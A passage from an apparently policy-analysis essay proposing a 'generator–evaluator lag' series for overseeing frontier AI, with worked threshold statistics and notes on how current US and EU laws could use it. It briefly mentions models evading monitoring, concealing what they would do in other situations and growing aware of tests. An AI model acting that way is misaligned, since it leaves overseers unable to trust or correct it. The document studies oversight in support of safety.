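| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

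GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. A limit based on loss alone would have held back GPT-4.5 instead of the higher-scoring models.

Kaplan also objects that a company can change the figure by choosing different training methods or test formats. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company building a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its loss would be infinite however capable it was. Comparing companies is difficult even when none of them manipulates the figure. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token.

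The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call these accumulated, unused improvements an *overhang*, because a company could apply them all at once when the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if an independent body enforces it, because they think even a temporary delay provides useful time.

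Kaplan would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others, and outside evaluators would check what the companies did. Several measures are harder to game than a single number, but they are also harder to turn into a rule, since companies could disagree about which one matters when the measures conflict.

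Pachocki's proposal quantifies the progress of models but not progress in monitoring them. A lag series could partly fill that gap by recording when evaluators catch up with a given level of work. However, it would measure only the ability to judge work. A model can write correct code while concealing what it would do in another situation, so monitoring behaviour would need its own tests.

### Information, review or a binding limit

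Used as background information, a lag series would mainly affect budgets. A government that saw evaluators falling behind in biology but not in code could direct research money to biology. A company could hire reviewers before its agents started producing work that its current staff couldn't check. Neither decision needs a precise estimate, so governments and companies could use the series this way before they trusted it enough for other purposes.

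A lag above some level would trigger a required review. The company might have experts re-mark a sample of work that AI evaluators had approved, or invite an outside auditor. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a similar role for limits on computing power, which should identify models that need scrutiny, while closer evaluations inform which safety measures apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies already use tests of dangerous capabilities to inform later decisions. A review is a reasonable response to a noisy measure because a false alarm mainly wastes experts' time.

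A binding limit would restrict what a company may do. It might bar agents from working unsupervised in a field until the lag there fell below six months. This sounds sensible, but a limit written in months can behave strangely. In the worked example from the section on running the series, generators' horizons double every four months and evaluators' every six. Suppose generators stop improving in month 24 because the limit has come into force:

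| Month | Generators' horizon | Evaluators' horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 128 hours | 32 hours | 8 months |
| 30 | 128 hours | 64 hours | 10 months |
| 36 | 128 hours | 128 hours | 12 months |

The lag keeps growing during the pause because evaluators are working through levels that generators reached later and later. By month 36, evaluators can judge everything generators can produce, but the latest lag is 12 months, so the company still fails the six-month test. A rule that ended the pause only when the lag fell below six months would keep the pause in force after it had achieved its purpose.

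A binding rule should therefore be based on task difficulty. If evaluators are reliable on tasks of up to eight hours, agents could do those tasks unsupervised, and a person would have to check anything longer. The rule would relax as evaluators improved, which would give developers a reason to invest in them. The lag would still help legislators judge how long the restriction was likely to last.

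### A six-month threshold and an estimate of five

Suppose a regulator wants a review whenever the true lag exceeds six months. The latest estimate is five months, with a standard error of two. If errors follow a normal distribution and every lag was equally plausible before the test (a "flat prior"), the chance that the true lag exceeds six months is:

1 − Φ((6 − 5)/2) = 1 − Φ(0.5) ≈ 31%

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The estimate is below the threshold, but the true lag has an almost one-in-three chance of being above it.

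The regulator could start a review only when the estimate exceeds six months, or be more cautious and start one at four. This table gives the chance of a mistake under each rule:

| True lag | Type of mistake | Review above 6 | Review above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | False alarm | 7% | 31% |
| 4 months | False alarm | 16% | 50% |
| 5 months | False alarm | 31% | 69% |
| 7 months | Missed warning | 31% | 7% |
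| 8 months | Missed warning | 16% | 2% |
| 9 months | Missed warning | 7% | 1% |

The better rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If a missed warning is four times as bad as an unnecessary review, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of exceeding the threshold is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At 31%, the regulator should start the review. With a standard error of two months, the chance reaches 20% at an estimate of 4.3 months, so reviews should begin there.

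For a rule that halts deployment, an unnecessary halt may be worse than a missed warning. If it is four times as bad, the regulator should wait until there is an 80% chance that the true lag exceeds six months, which happens at an estimate of 7.7 months. With the same series and six-month threshold, a regulator can reasonably start a review at an estimate of 4.3 months but halt deployment only at 7.7.

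Earlier evidence also changes the probabilities. Suppose previous results had suggested a lag of three months, also with an error of two. Combining them with the new estimate gives four months with an error of 1.4, and the chance of exceeding six months falls to 8%. If the previous results had suggested seven months, the combined estimate would be six and the chance would be 50%. Developers would argue for using the lower earlier estimate and campaigners for the higher one, so the regulator should choose its method before it sees the result.

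More frequent reports produce more false alarms. If the true lag is four months and the regulator checks four independent estimates a year against a six-month threshold, at least one estimate will exceed the threshold in about half of all years. Requiring two high results in a row would prevent most of these false alarms, but it would also delay a warranted review by at least one report. If the true lag were seven months, the first two results would both exceed the threshold only 48% of the time.

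Making the series more precise would help more than refining the rule. With a standard error of one month, an estimate of five months would leave a 16% chance that the true lag exceeded six months. But halving the standard error takes about four times as many independent tasks, and more tasks would not remove errors that affect all of them, such as biased estimates of how long the tasks take people.

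### Where current laws leave room

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with the most capable models. None of them appears to require developers to measure or report a generator–evaluator lag, but each has a place where such a measurement could be used.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Developers choose their own thresholds, so a developer could include a limit based on evaluators. Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, this voluntary limit would become enforceable, which might make companies reluctant to include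 it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The act also provides for an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that publishes annual reports. Those reports could include a lag as background without any change to the law.

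Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits may be the most useful opportunity in the United States to apply a lag series. If a company's safety case relied on AI reviewers, an auditor could run those reviewers on test items from the series and compare their results with those of the best evaluators available. A host would need to begin testing in 2027 to have results ready for the first audits.

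The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, signatories define tiers of risk, allow a safety margin and estimate when they will reach the next tier. Knowing the lag would help them set that margin. If a company expected to reach the next tier in three months, but evaluators in that field usually took eight months to catch up, it would need another safeguard for the five months in between.

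A lag series could help expose a gap in the American laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, such a threshold can miss capable models partly because computing power relates to capability differently after pretraining than during it. A lag series dates generators by what they can do, so it would include these models however little computing power their training used.

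Industry standards could include a measure of lag sooner than any of these laws could. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI companies agreed under the White House Accord to establish safety standards, and that loss could be part of the discussion of those standards.

### Gaming, averages and false comfort

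Making the lag a target would give companies more reason to game it, for example by training evaluators on the test. Larsen and colleagues answer the same objection to a limit on loss by arguing that auditors would probably notice egregious gaming and could then improve the standard. That argument is weaker for a small lag series, because gaming that adds a few points of accuracy can change the measured lag by months and may look like ordinary progress.

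A lag has one advantage over loss as a target. Without gaming the measure, a company can meet a limit on loss only by building a weaker base model, but it can reduce the lag by building better evaluators, which is what the policy is meant to encourage. Policymakers can also keep the stakes low at first. A company has little reason to corrupt a test if a bad result leads to a few weeks of expert checking, but much more if it delays a product.

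An average lag can hide a long lag in a dangerous field. Evaluators might be two months behind in ordinary code and a year behind in biology, and a series dominated by code would barely show it. Publishing a separate lag for each field, with a review when any one exceeds the threshold, would expose the problem but increase false alarms. If five fields each have a true lag of four months, with a standard error of two months and independent errors, there is a 58% chance that at least one estimate will exceed a six-month threshold. Retesting any flagged field on new tasks would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 12%. The publisher would need enough tasks in every field for retesting, so it may be better to cover two or three dangerous fields well than to spread the tasks across ten.

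The hardest objection to answer is that a short lag could falsely reassure people, since a company can have a good evaluator and still skip the review. Pachocki also expects current methods of auditing models to get worse, and models to become more aware of tests, as loss falls further. The evidence behind a short lag could therefore weaken as more people come to rely on it.

Publishing how much work gets reviewed would reveal skipped reviews. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how well the company oversees its agents' actions, alongside measures of AI-led research and the allocation of computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic described its methods so that other companies could use them. A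 regulator could read the share of work reviewed together with the lag, because a short lag means little at a company where nobody reviews half of the agents' work.

Regulators can also treat a long lag as a reason to add checks without ever treating a short one as a reason to remove them. But developers would then gain less from a good result, so they might be less willing to give the host access to the unreleased models that the series needs.
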